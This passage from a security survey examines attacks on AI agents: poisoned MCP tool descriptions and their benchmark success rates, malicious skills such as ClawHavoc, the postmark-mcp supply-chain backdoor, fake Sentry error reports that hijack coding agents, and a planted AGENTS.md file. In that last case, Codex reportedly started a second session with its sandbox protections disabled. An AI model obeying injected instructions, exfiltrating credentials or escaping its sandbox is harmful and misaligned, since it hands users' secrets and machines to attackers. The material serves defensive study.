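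### How often models obey: the MCPTox benchmark

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, made the first large measurement of attacks through tool descriptions, using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools in total. In each test, they added one poisoned tool to a server's real ones and gave the model an everyday request. The attack counted as successful only if the model used one of the server's legitimate tools to follow the instructions in the poisoned description.

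The current version of the paper reports 1,348 test cases, up from 1,312 in an earlier version. But its breakdown by attack type adds up to 1,497, so the exact number is unclear.

Wang and colleagues tested 16 models in 20 settings, running four of the models both with and without a reasoning mode. Attack success averaged 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed one detail of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded more often (46.7%) than attacks that needed an unrelated call (26.7% or 36.7%, depending on the type). A monitor that checks only which tool the agent calls would miss the changed details.

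Models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually carried out the user's request without acting on the hidden instruction. This avoids the immediate harm, but the user doesn't learn that one of their servers is malicious. In another 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. The benchmark counts these cases as failed attacks even though the description had clearly influenced the model, so the success rates somewhat understate how often models were manipulated.

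The paper also concludes that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because they follow instructions better. There is good evidence that reasoning increases vulnerability, since turning it on raised attack success by 22 to 35 percentage points in all four Qwen3 models. The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is weak, since Qwen3-14B was less vulnerable than Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-235B was less vulnerable than Qwen3-32B, with or without reasoning.

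Wang and colleagues took attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides instructions in tool outputs, and put them into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning and never without it. The texts written for MCPTox succeeded 41.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.0% without it. The researchers suggest that position matters, because a tool's output is the newest text in the context when the model reads it, while a description is one of many entries that stay near the top.

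That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of position. It used a single model, and the comparison does not include how well the same texts work on that model as tool outputs. The result also does not show that descriptions are safer than outputs, since the purpose-written texts worked well in descriptions. An agent that passes a test of malicious tool outputs may still fail a test of malicious descriptions.

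### Newer models, and the software around them

Most of the MCPTox models are now obsolete. In July 2026, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli) ran a broader test with 18 models and 12 set-ups. The set-ups were 11 frameworks (software libraries for building a harness) and, as a baseline, OpenAI's plain programming interface. Each combination of model and set-up was tested on 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 trials. The agents could actually read files and send web requests, and a server standing in for the attacker's recorded what it received.

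The attack succeeded in 22.9% of the trials that produced a result. This figure includes some scenarios that put the malicious text in a tool's output or in stored memory instead of a tool description. The rate was 27.2% for the 26 scenarios in the main tool-poisoning class.

The trials counted as successes had three different outcomes. The planted secret demonstrably reached the attacker's server in only 255 trials, or 2.8% of those with a result. In another 487, the agent contacted the server without sending the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the agent made the kind of tool call the attacker wanted, but no resulting traffic was recorded. However, 1,067 of those calls went to dummy tools on the malicious server that were designed to send nothing onwards, and a real attacker could have built working ones. The true rate of harm is therefore between 2.8% and 22.9%, and probably well above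 the lower figure.

The choice of model made an enormous difference:

| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Refusals have become much more common in the best models. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 trials (about 42%), citing the poisoned description as the reason. The highest refusal rate in MCPTox was 3%. However, in four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

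These results do not support a general rule that more capable models are more vulnerable. Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones, but attacks succeeded 43.7% of the time against Mistral Large 3, compared with 21.6% against its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli attribute the differences mainly to how much each company invests in safety training. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) reports a smaller comparison, using tools that web pages offer to agents. When the attack relied on the wording of the tool description, average success rates were 0 to 18 percentage points lower for three recent models than for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of the wordings still worked 59% of the time.

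The lowest rates do not prove immunity, for two reasons. The scenarios are based on published attacks, and Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that some models' training data may have included similar ones, so a new attack might succeed more often. They also did not measure how well each model performed its ordinary tasks, so a model that seldom manages to call a tool would look safe. DeepSeek-R1 may be an example. Attacks on it succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox and 3.6% of the time here, and such a large gap probably has more to do with the test conditions than with safety. Rates from different benchmarks should not be compared directly.

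The frameworks added almost no protection. Attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in eight of them, compared with 25.3% for the plain interface with no framework. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of every framework and found none that checks tool descriptions before passing them to the model.

Three frameworks fell outside that range, all by accident of design:

- AG2 had a rate of 4.6%, because its machinery for running tools rarely completed the outgoing call. The model still tried to make it.
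- Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6%. It refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios before the model saw anything. Without the 250 trials this affected, its rate would be 25.0%, the same as everyone else's.
- smolagents had the highest rate, 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as pieces of program code, and models may have had less safety training on that format.

Huang and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. But six of their seven clients ran the same model, so their test could hardly have revealed differences between models. They did examine finished applications, including dialogs and warnings that a test of libraries leaves out. Both studies can be right about what they measured, because the libraries offer no protection and some applications built with them add a little.

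Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of their findings to four organisations, which rejected all of them. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library is supposed to pass on exactly what the server supplies. Microsoft, answering for its AutoGen framework, said its documentation already describes MCP servers as trusted. The maintainers of the protocol's software kit said the protection is the harness's review of tool calls, the same safeguard that Trail of Bits had criticised.

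The vendors' argument is reasonable, since anyone who installs an ordinary program also has to trust its author. The comparison is weaker for a remote server, which runs no code on the user's machine. A dishonest calculator service could do little worse on its own than return wrong sums, but it can influence what happens to the user's email when it is connected to an agent with access to that email.

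### Scanning the descriptions

A poisoned description should be easier to find than a backdoor because its instruction is readable text. But harmless descriptions also instruct the model, which makes poisoned ones harder to pick out. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) surveyed 1,856 MCP tools. About 65% of the main descriptions only stated what the tool does, but 77% of the descriptions of individual inputs also set conditions on their use.

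Some legitimate descriptions tell the model to use a different tool. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found six suspicious descriptions in a public registry, four of which were demonstrations of the attack. One of the other two told the model to finish its current task and then call a second tool that marks an email as handled. This instruction has the same form as a shadowing attack and differs only in purpose.

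Scanners built for tool descriptions raise false alarms and miss many attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote one that looks for instruction-like patterns, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios (44.4%) and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). Six of those nine descriptions merely mentioned a related tool from the same server. All the detections came from the instruction patterns. In some of the 25 missed scenarios, the malicious text was not in the description, so a description scanner could not have detected it.

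At a false positive rate of 7.2%, a user with 50 harmless tools would get three or four false warnings. That is tolerable if the warnings appear only once, when the user installs the tools, but the user would still be exposed to more than half of the attacks.

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, tested Cisco's mcp-scanner, which companies can already use, with its offline rules. It flagged 15.9% of 731 sessions in which a tampered server did harm and 16.3% of 1,140 other sessions, which is no better than chance.

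The comparison is a little unfair to the scanner. Some of the 1,140 "other" sessions included a tampered server whose attack had no effect, and a warning about one of those could be correct. Also, 52 of the 82 kinds of tampering changed what the server did without altering its list of tools, so no scanner of descriptions could detect them. If the harmful sessions were spread evenly over the 82 kinds, even a perfect description scanner would have caught only about 37%. The rest of the shortfall came from rules that look for set phrases and miss the same instruction when it is worded differently.

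Some scanners also inspect a tool's code. According to *MalTool* (2026), two such scanners flagged from 30% to over 50% of harmless real tools in most categories. Two of the researchers manually examined 200 randomly chosen flagged tools and found nothing explicitly malicious.

Another approach is to check, after the model has read the tool descriptions, which of them influenced its decision. *MindGuard* (2025) does this by inspecting the model's internal activity. Shaikh and Montaruli give its precision as 94–99%, meaning nearly all its alarms were correct. The test used MCPTox cases but excluded those where the model neither ignored the attack nor fully obeyed it, which probably made the task easier. MindGuard also needs access to the model's internals, so it cannot protect an agent that uses a commercial model through an API.

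King and colleagues trained a classifier on agents' transcripts together with records of what their tools did to files and the network. It caught 92.2% of the harmful sessions in the comparison with Cisco's scanner, with a false positive rate of 3.8%. Its training data came from the same collection of attacks as the test sessions. It also classifies a session only after the session has ended, so a company can identify a malicious server this way but can't stop the data from leaving during that session.

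### Rewriting the descriptions from the code

A more radical answer is to discard the server's descriptions and write new ones. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTDESC*, generate each description from the tool's source code, on the principle that the code determines what the tool does whatever its author says about it. Their system works in three stages:

1. It traces which parts of the program the tool can actually reach, and a language model removes the rest.
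2. A language model describes what remains. The system first deletes all comments and shortens long names, because an attacker could hide instructions or advertising there.
3. An agent tries out the claims in the new description by running the tool, and the system deletes any claim that turns out to be false.

A tool description can also manipulate a model without containing an instruction, by exaggerating the tool's merits so that the model chooses it over a better one. A scanner has little to detect in such text.

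Ye and colleagues tested the system on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and 87.7% on average with the rewritten ones, so the rewriting did not make the tools harder to use. The gain is less certain, because the researchers derived half of the tasks from the rewritten descriptions, which may have favoured those descriptions. Generating a description cost $0.013 and took about 26 seconds with the cheapest commercial model in the test.

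Sometimes the new text was more informative than the old. One spreadsheet tool blocked certain unsafe formulas, but its description did not mention this. When the tool blocked an agent's formula, the agent wrote the same formula with another tool. Once the description stated the restriction, the agent refused the unsafe task from the start.

Ye and colleagues tested security on seven publicly known poisoned tools. None of the malicious or misleading wording reappeared in the new descriptions, as one would expect, since the system never uses the original description. The sample was small, and the researchers compared the texts without running the attacks. They also had a language model rename parts of the code over 15 rounds to make a tool look more attractive. An agent choosing between the original and the renamed version picked the renamed one 44.7% to 67.4% of the time, compared with 50%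 by chance, and the rate did not rise from round to round.

The method has two large gaps. It needs the source code, which the operator of a remote server does not have to reveal. Ye and colleagues had to drop eight of the 20 servers they first drew at random because those servers were remote or required a paid account. The method also assumes that the code is not malicious. An accurate description of a tool that steals files would be little use to an agent if the theft happened somewhere the description did not cover, and the researchers leave such tools to malware scanners.

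## Malicious tools and skills in public registries

The attack success rates given so far come from laboratory experiments. The real-world attackers researchers have caught relied mostly on ordinary malicious code and on deceiving people, and much less on text that manipulates a model.

### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark is a commercial service that sends email for other software. In September 2025 somebody copied the code of its MCP server and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, the main public repository for JavaScript packages. Postmark says it had not published its own server on npm, so developers had no official package there to compare with the fake.

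The early versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the developer. The security company Koi found the change after its automated scanner flagged the version for behaving differently from earlier ones and its researchers read the code. Koi called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September. The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm, which did not protect people who had already installed it.

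Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first version to 15 September and the malicious one to no later than 17 September. The package was therefore clean for only about two days, although Koi stresses that the developer built up trust over 15 clean versions and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. Users probably trusted the package more because of its borrowed name, its genuine code and its developer's 31 other packages than because of its own track record.

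The number of victims is unknown. Koi estimated 300 organisations by assuming that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. If each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, that would be 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. The Hacker News (2025) gives 1,643 downloads in total, which fits a package that existed for about ten days. But Koi admits that the 20% is a guess, and one developer can download a package many times.

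### Code or description?

The postmark-mcp attacker changed the package's code and left the tool's description alone, though writers often cite the case as tool poisoning. Koi's report attributes the theft to one line of code and says nothing else changed in the version that added it. Snyk compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 and found no other notable difference. It calls the attack a code backdoor and distinguishes it from attacks that work through prompts or context.

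The code that Snyk published shows that the model had little way to detect the blind copy. The tool's description listed inputs such as the recipient, subject and text, but did not mention a blind copy. After each call, the tool returned a message confirming that the email had been sent. In the notation of the agent loop, the weights θ and the context c were clean, the action aₖ was what the user wanted, and the observation oₖ looked normal. The tampering was in the program that carried out the call, so an ordinary script with no AI in it would have leaked the same emails by using that program.

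The incident is therefore a software supply-chain attack that happened to reach its victims through an agent's tool, and it fits none of the three attack points.

This attack requires different defences from those used against poisoned tool descriptions. A model that ignored every hidden instruction would still have leaked the emails. An approval dialog that displayed all the inputs would have shown a correct call, and a scanner that checked tool descriptions would have found nothing. Snyk advised companies to block the attacker's domain on their networks, but this would probably not have stopped the copies, because they were sent through Postmark's own service. Comparing the code of successive versions did reveal the attack, and users could find the extra recipient in their email logs.

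### Why one approval does not cover later versions

postmark-mcp is also a common example of a post-approval change, which is fair for anyone who installed a clean version and then updated. Since the clean versions were current for two days at most, many users may have installed the malicious version from the start. For them, nothing changed after approval, and a careful review on the day of installation could have caught the theft.

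A user's review of a tool's description applies to the description the harness later loads only if the two are identical. A harness can check this by storing a hash of the reviewed description and comparing it with the hash of the loaded one, but many don't. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* tested Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline, and found that they fetch a server's latest descriptions when they restart or reconnect, without validating them. A common way of launching servers installed from npm also downloads the newest code each time. The operator of a remote server can replace both its descriptions and its code without the user's machine downloading any code.

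Someone other than the original author can also make the change. The same study found 212 listed servers whose owners had deleted their GitHub accounts, so a stranger could register the account name and put a new server at the old address. Another 304 were open to a similar takeover because their owners had renamed their accounts. The researchers didn't take over any of them, and they report no sign that anyone else had.

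*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) measured how often entries in the official MCP registry change, using 120 observations over 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way and 3.3% had a new description. These descriptions are blurbs of up to 100 characters that people see in the registry. The tool descriptions that models read come from the servers, and Bharti knew of no study that had measured how often those change.

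A change to a tool's description is weak evidence of an attack. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) examined the version histories of 515 MCP servers and lists rewritten tool descriptions among the ordinary patterns of maintenance. If a harness warned users about every change, most warnings would be about legitimate edits, and users would soon learn to dismiss them without reading.

### Counting poisoned descriptions

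*A First Look* also searched for poisoned descriptions. The researchers collected 67,057 servers from six registries in mid-2025 and scanned the descriptions in four of those registries. They flagged 18 servers, but may have counted some more than once because different entries can point to the same code.

Six of the 18 were on the registry mcp.so, including the four demonstrations of the attack mentioned earlier. The other two were cases of tool confusion, which arises when two servers offer tools with the same name. In the researchers' tests, Cursor always ran whichever tool came first in its list, even if the model had chosen the other one. A description that tells the model to call a second tool by name risks this mistake, because another server may offer a tool with that name. The developers in these two cases were careless, but nothing suggests that they meant harm.

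The search confirmed no real attack on mcp.so. How reassuring that is depends on what share of poisoned descriptions the filter catches. If that share is r and each catch is independent, the filter misses all of k poisoned descriptions with probability (1 − r)ᵏ. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner rejected 44.4% of their attack scenarios. If the filter caught the same share, five poisoned descriptions would all escape about 5% of the time. If it caught only 5%, all five would escape 77% of the time. Nobody measured r for this filter, which looked for variations on one well-known phrase and for tags that demand attention, so it would have missed an instruction in ordinary wording. The count is decent evidence that crude poisoning was rare in mid-2025, but almost no evidence about how common careful poisoning was.

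Newer surveys have not settled the matter. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 servers on the open internet in July 2026 and recorded tool-poisoning findings on 47 of them, or 11%. These findings are not confirmed attacks, and scanners of MCP servers often raise false alarms. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) tested such scanners on the largest collection of running servers so far, and fewer than half of the sampled alerts survived a manual check, according to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026). *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) covers 10,121 servers and 90,200 tools, and its reports are more reliable, with 124 of 150 confirmed. But these reports concern exploitable flaws in tools, which an honest programmer can create by accident.

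Dead entries in a registry also make any rate of poisoning look low. Afsar tried to start 400 installable servers drawn at random from the official registry, and only 48.8% worked. Most of the failures were not caused by missing passwords. None of these surveys measures the share of poisoned tools among those that people actually run, which is the figure that matters to users.

### ClawHavoc

The largest known incident involves agent skills. A skill is a text file of instructions for a particular kind of task, sometimes packaged with scripts for the agent to run. ClawHub is a public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can act on its user's computer and accounts. ClawHub let anyone upload skills by default (The Hacker News, 2026).

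In early February 2026 Koi published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. It found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to come from a single campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. They posed as cryptocurrency tools, video summarisers, automatic updaters and, under misspelt names, ClawHub's own software.

Most of the malicious skills contained no malware themselves, but their documentation listed a "prerequisite", a separate program that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Two others hid a backdoor in otherwise functional code, and another, disguised as a weather tool, sent out the agent's credentials file.

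The false prerequisites could have fooled either an agent or its user. An agent with permission to run commands might install the program itself, while a more cautious one might pass the instruction on to its user. The Hacker News quotes a researcher who describes the campaign as social engineering, aimed at persuading users to run the commands. Koi doesn't say how many machines were infected or how often an agent installed the program.

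### Where a skill carries its poison

*MalSkillBench* (2026) identifies three places where a skill can be malicious: its metadata, its instructions and its scripts. The metadata works much like a tool description and influences whether the agent selects the skill. The instructions enter the context when the agent uses the skill, and the scripts can do harm that the model never sees, as in postmark-mcp. A single download can therefore combine text that steers the model with code that bypasses it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a skill has the agent's own authority, so a malicious skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to.

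Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, studied which of these places attackers use. They collected 98,380 skills from two other registries in January 2026 and searched the text and scripts for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake passwords as bait, and 762 showed at least one suspicious behaviour. Two researchers independently confirmed 157 as malicious.

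The 157 skills contained 632 separate malicious features, 84.2% of them in the instruction file and only 8.5% in scripts. An instruction file can also contain commands, so this does not mean that attackers now mainly manipulate models. When Liu and colleagues sorted the same features by technique, only 33.1% were attacks through instructions. The most common technique was downloading and running outside code.

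The study distinguishes "data thieves", who run outside code to steal credentials, from "agent hijackers", who override the agent's instructions. Of the 157 skills, 110 were of the first type, 16 were of the second, and 8 combined both techniques. One actor used templates to produce 54.1% of the skills, so the predominance of theft in this sample partly reflects that actor's habits.

### How many skills are malicious?

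Published estimates range from less than one in 600 to nearly one in three:

| Source | Skills examined | Share | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 in two registries, January 2026 | 0.16% | malicious behaviour seen in a test run |
| Koi, first report | 2,857 on ClawHub | 11.9% | skills judged malicious by Koi |
| Koi, update of 16 February | over 10,700 on ClawHub | under 8% | the same |
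| *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* | ClawHub | over 30% | skills labelled suspicious or malicious |

The highest figure comes from *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026), which relied on the platform's own warning labels and included skills that were merely suspicious. Between Koi's two reports, the number of malicious skills rose from 341 to 824, but their share of the registry fell because the registry grew faster. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* separately counted at least 1,184 malicious skills; ClawHub held 3,498 skills at the time, after a large removal.

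The 0.16% is a lower bound. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, and Liu and colleagues later reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. They judged 1.9% of those reviewed to be attacks that the test had missed. At that rate, the 4,130 candidates would add about 78 malicious skills to the 157. Another 93.2% of those reviewed contained dormant triggers that had not activated in time. If a modest share of these are malicious, the true total is several times higher.

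Much of the remaining difference is probably real. One campaign uploaded hundreds of near-identical entries to ClawHub, which raises the share of malicious entries without a proportional rise in downloads. A user who picks a well-known skill faces a different risk from a user who installs one with a misspelt name.

### Pinning, signing and registry review

Pinning means the user's software accepts only the version somebody has reviewed, usually identified by a hash. Pinning postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have prevented the theft, but a user who pinned it to 1.0.16 without reading the code would have kept the backdoor. Pinning also delays security fixes, so somebody has to keep reviewing new versions.

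Pinning works less well for remote servers, where a user can pin the description but not the code behind it. Remote servers now outnumber installable ones in the official registry. In August 2026 Afsar counted 12,004 servers available only remotely and 10,530 available only as installable packages. By 24 October the registry listed 31,326 active entries with a usable remote address, according to *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026).

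*ProbeID* (2026) shows that a tool's behavior can change without a new version number. The researchers recorded how tools on 16 servers answered certain calls, then repeated the same calls over the following weeks. Seven tools gave different answers, although every server still reported its original version. Such a change can be innocent, for example when the underlying service is updated. The researchers also built a check that compares a tool's current answers with the recorded ones before an agent uses the tool. The check blocked only three of seven tools that had changed in the registry. Three of the four it let through had only one recorded call to compare, so more recordings might help.

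A skill can also tell people to install software that changes even when the skill itself is pinned. A ClawHavoc skill told people to install a program from a server where the attacker could replace it at any time, so pinning the skill would have fixed only its text. A reviewer has to check whatever a skill downloads as well as the skill itself.

Signing ties a tool definition to its publisher. *ETDI* (2025) proposes this for MCP, together with a fixed version number and a list of permissions for each definition. The publisher computes a signature

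σ = Sign(sk, H(d, v, p))

where d is the definition, v the version, p the permissions, H a hash function and sk the publisher's secret key. The harness verifies σ with the matching public key. If the description or the permissions change, the old signature no longer fits, so the publisher has to issue a new version and the harness can ask the user to approve it again. This would stop a stranger from impersonating a known publisher, and would make silent changes to a description visible.

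A signature identifies a tool's publisher but doesn't show that the tool is safe. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed every version, and because the tool's definition never changed, its signature would have stayed valid after the theft began. Signing the whole package would have revealed that the code had changed but not why, since publishers sign new code with every update. Signatures would have helped only users who insisted on one from Postmark itself. The permissions in ETDI would not have helped much either, since an email tool needs permission to send email.

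The official MCP registry already checks origin to some extent. Bharti explains that every server's name belongs to a GitHub account or internet domain that the publisher has shown they control. This makes impersonation harder, but an attacker can still publish under their own account.

Registries can also review what they list. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned seven skill registries, and manual review confirmed 400 of the 620 skills it flagged as malicious. Of the confirmed skills, 262 were in three registries that say they already run security checks, including ClawHub. Those checks therefore miss some malicious skills, but the miss rate is unknown because nobody knows how many they had blocked. *After the Party* (2026) similarly argues that ClawHub's use of a scanner does not show that the scanner's verdicts are right. *SkillScreen* (2026) screens a skill's instruction file and leaves behaviour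 that exists only in bundled scripts to other tools, so it might catch a false prerequisite but would miss a backdoor hidden in those scripts.

Scanner verdicts also go out of date. Bharti runs a scanner of registry descriptions, and 747 of its 18,543 verdicts (4%) referred to text that the registry no longer published. Rechecking the 5% of servers that changed most often in the past would catch only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions change, and this method cannot rank new servers. Bharti recommends rechecking a description as soon as its hash changes, with a periodic sweep of the whole registry. About 39 descriptions change each day among 19,000 servers, which is few enough for human reviewers to check. Only a review of the code would have exposed postmark-mcp, however, and reviewing the code behind each change would take far more work.

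The registries deleted all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported, but as with postmark-mcp, this did not remove copies that people had already installed. Each user has to find out about the problem, uninstall the tool and replace any passwords it could have read.

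## Poisoned files, web pages and logs that a working agent reads

A user who installs only trustworthy tools can still lose control of an agent, because the agent reads web pages, emails, downloaded files and error logs that strangers can write.

### Fake error reports

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running software so that developers can see what has broken. A website that uses Sentry reports errors from its visitors' browsers, so its pages have to contain a key for sending them. The key is public by design. Anyone can use it to send a report, but it gives no access to existing reports.

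Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) describes an attack that the company named "agentjacking". Tenet, which specialises in securing agents, sent Sentry fake bug reports that presented a command as Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetched the fake report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the command with the developer's privileges. An attacker could obtain cloud keys, repository credentials and other secrets this way.

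The attacker needed only the public key. They did not have to break into Sentry, contact the developer or persuade anyone to install a tool. The agent trusted the report because it came from a service the developer had chosen to connect.

Sentry's server was genuine and could not run commands. It returned the data it held, and the agent then used its separate shell tool. A company that vetted each tool separately would have found nothing wrong with either, because the danger came from giving one agent both access to outside text and a way to run commands.

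Tenet also told the agents in advance to treat tool output as untrusted, but they still ran the command. In an interview with TechSpective (2026), Tenet's Barak Sternberg suggested that the agent treats the fix as the conclusion of its own investigation, so it does not apply the warning about outside data. This is an interpretation rather than a measurement. A simpler explanation is that the agent receives data and instructions through a single channel, where the warning is only more text.

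### What the 85% and the 2,388 count

The two best-known figures from the report are an 85% success rate and 2,388 exposed organisations. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* attributes the 85% to controlled tests on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* mentions it alongside tests on more than 100 real-world targets. Neither article gives the number of trials, so readers can't judge how precise the rate is. If it came from 17 successes in 20 trials, for example, the 95% confidence interval would be about 62% to 97%.

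It is also unclear what kind of trials the 85% figure covers. Tenet writes that over 100 agents acted on its fake errors "in controlled testing", but also that it confirmed this at organisations ranging from Fortune 500 companies to independent developers. According to TechSpective, one of the agents belonged to a company worth about $250 billion. At least some of the agents were therefore working in real companies, and the figure could describe those agents, laboratory runs, or both.

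The 2,388 is a count of organisations whose keys would accept a stranger's report. It does not count compromised organisations, or even organisations that use coding agents. For one of them to come to harm, several things have to happen:

risk = P(an agent reads the fake report) × P(it obeys, having read it) × P(the harness lets the command run)

The 85% covers at most the last two factors. The first depends on whether the organisation has connected an agent to Sentry and whether anyone asks it to look at the errors. If Tenet sent reports to all 2,388 organisations, the 100 or so responses would be about 4%.

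The same caution applies to Tenet's follow-up. In *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, Coker (2026) relays Tenet's finding that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable to fake reports. Sternberg told TechSpective that Cloudflare and Datadog, two other software-monitoring services, also accept reports through public keys. If "vulnerable" again means that a service would accept a stranger's report, the figure measures how many of these companies are exposed, not how often an attack would succeed.

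Tenet's claim that no security control catches the attack is too strong. Firewalls and malware scanners would probably miss it, because an authorised agent runs a command on behalf of an authorised user. But a sandbox without network access would have blocked the download, an approval prompt would have shown the command, and an agent with few credentials would have had little to leak. Tenet, which sells runtime protection for agents, concludes that the agent's runtime is the only place left to stop the attack.

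### Whose problem is it?

Tenet notified Sentry on 3 June, six days before publishing. Hyrax (2026) reports that Sentry acknowledged the problem the same day but declined to fix the root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter for one string from Tenet's attack, but an attacker could get past it by wording the report differently.

Sentry has a point, because it exists to collect whatever a broken program sends and can't know which reports an agent will later read. Sternberg doesn't dispute this, but he doesn't think it excuses anyone. He says that Sentry can't see what happens in a customer's agent session, and that a model company such as Anthropic knows too little about each customer's business to tell a legitimate installation from a malicious one. He compares this to the early years of cloud computing, before providers and customers had agreed on who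 had to secure what.

Error reports are only one example of text that agents trust too readily. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes research in which agents, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes, installed unknown code on company networks. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, says this happens because agents treat software vendors' documentation as "ground truth", and that the people supervising them don't question it either.

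Attackers seem to be taking an interest in indirect prompt injection. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a July report by the security company Check Point, whose detections of such injections rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. A detection doesn't mean an attack succeeded, and some detections are surely false alarms or security tests. A steady rate of false alarms could account for many of the detections but not for the increase, unless the detector changed. Check Point also found attackers planting configuration files that agents load in session after session.

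### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security, a company that sells monitoring for agents, reported a case of this kind in October 2026. Its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing a known malicious package. According to the company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, the order to install it came from an instruction file in the user's Downloads folder.

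Many coding agents look for a file such as AGENTS.md when they start. It normally contains project conventions that the agent is supposed to follow, such as how to run the tests. This is reasonable in a project folder, because the user or a colleague wrote the file. But browsers save files from the web into the Downloads folder, and Forever Security points out that a web page can put an AGENTS.md there without the user clicking anything. David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Chrome, Edge and Firefox allow this by default but show a notification, whereas Brave asks first.

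Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's machine, though Forever Security demonstrated that a web page could have delivered it.

The company then ran the attacker's file, unchanged, on Codex in an isolated virtual machine. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex followed its instructions and changed its own settings. Those settings apply to the whole machine, so every later Codex session would load the attacker's entry, whichever folder the user was working in.

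The harness carries out the altered settings without any input from the model, whereas a poisoned note takes effect only when the agent reads it again. Neither deleting the original file nor switching to a model that resists prompt injection would reverse the change. The user would have to find and remove the entry, then replace any credentials the agent could have exposed.

Codex's sandbox blocked network access at first, but Codex then started a second session with the protections switched off. David writes that the planted file contained the instruction to do this, while KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) quotes Forever Security as saying that the model itself wrote the option that switched them off. In either case, the sandbox failed because the agent could start a copy of itself outside the sandbox.

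Forever Security wrote its own file for Claude Code. In about half of the attempts, the agent changed a setting so that its traffic, including the user's login token, went to a server the researchers controlled. They then used the token to act as the user. In about a fifth of attempts, they also got code to run in the same session. Claude Code normally asks for approval before making such a change, and it often refused. A user who approves everything automatically would lose part of that protection.

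These are a vendor's own figures, and some need qualifying:

- The rate of over 90% comes mostly from tests with a harmless program in place of the malware. David reports that the researchers ran the real package only once.
- The malware campaign behind the package targets Windows, but the planted file relied on a macOS program. It is therefore uncertain how much damage the package would have done on the customer's machine.
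- Forever Security's summary says that about half of its customers run an agent inside the Downloads folder. Its note to security managers says that half of the companies it measured had employees running these assistants, which is a much weaker claim.

The company argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys its instruction file is working as intended. This is too generous, because a harness could refuse to load instruction files from Downloads, or ask the user about any file it has not seen before, much as operating systems already do with programs from the internet. It could also block the agent's access to the harness's own settings. Until harnesses do this, KIberblick advises starting agents only in a known project folder. A subfolder of Downloads is not safe either, because Claude Code also reads instruction files in the folders above its starting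 folder.

### Stored memory and retrieved documents

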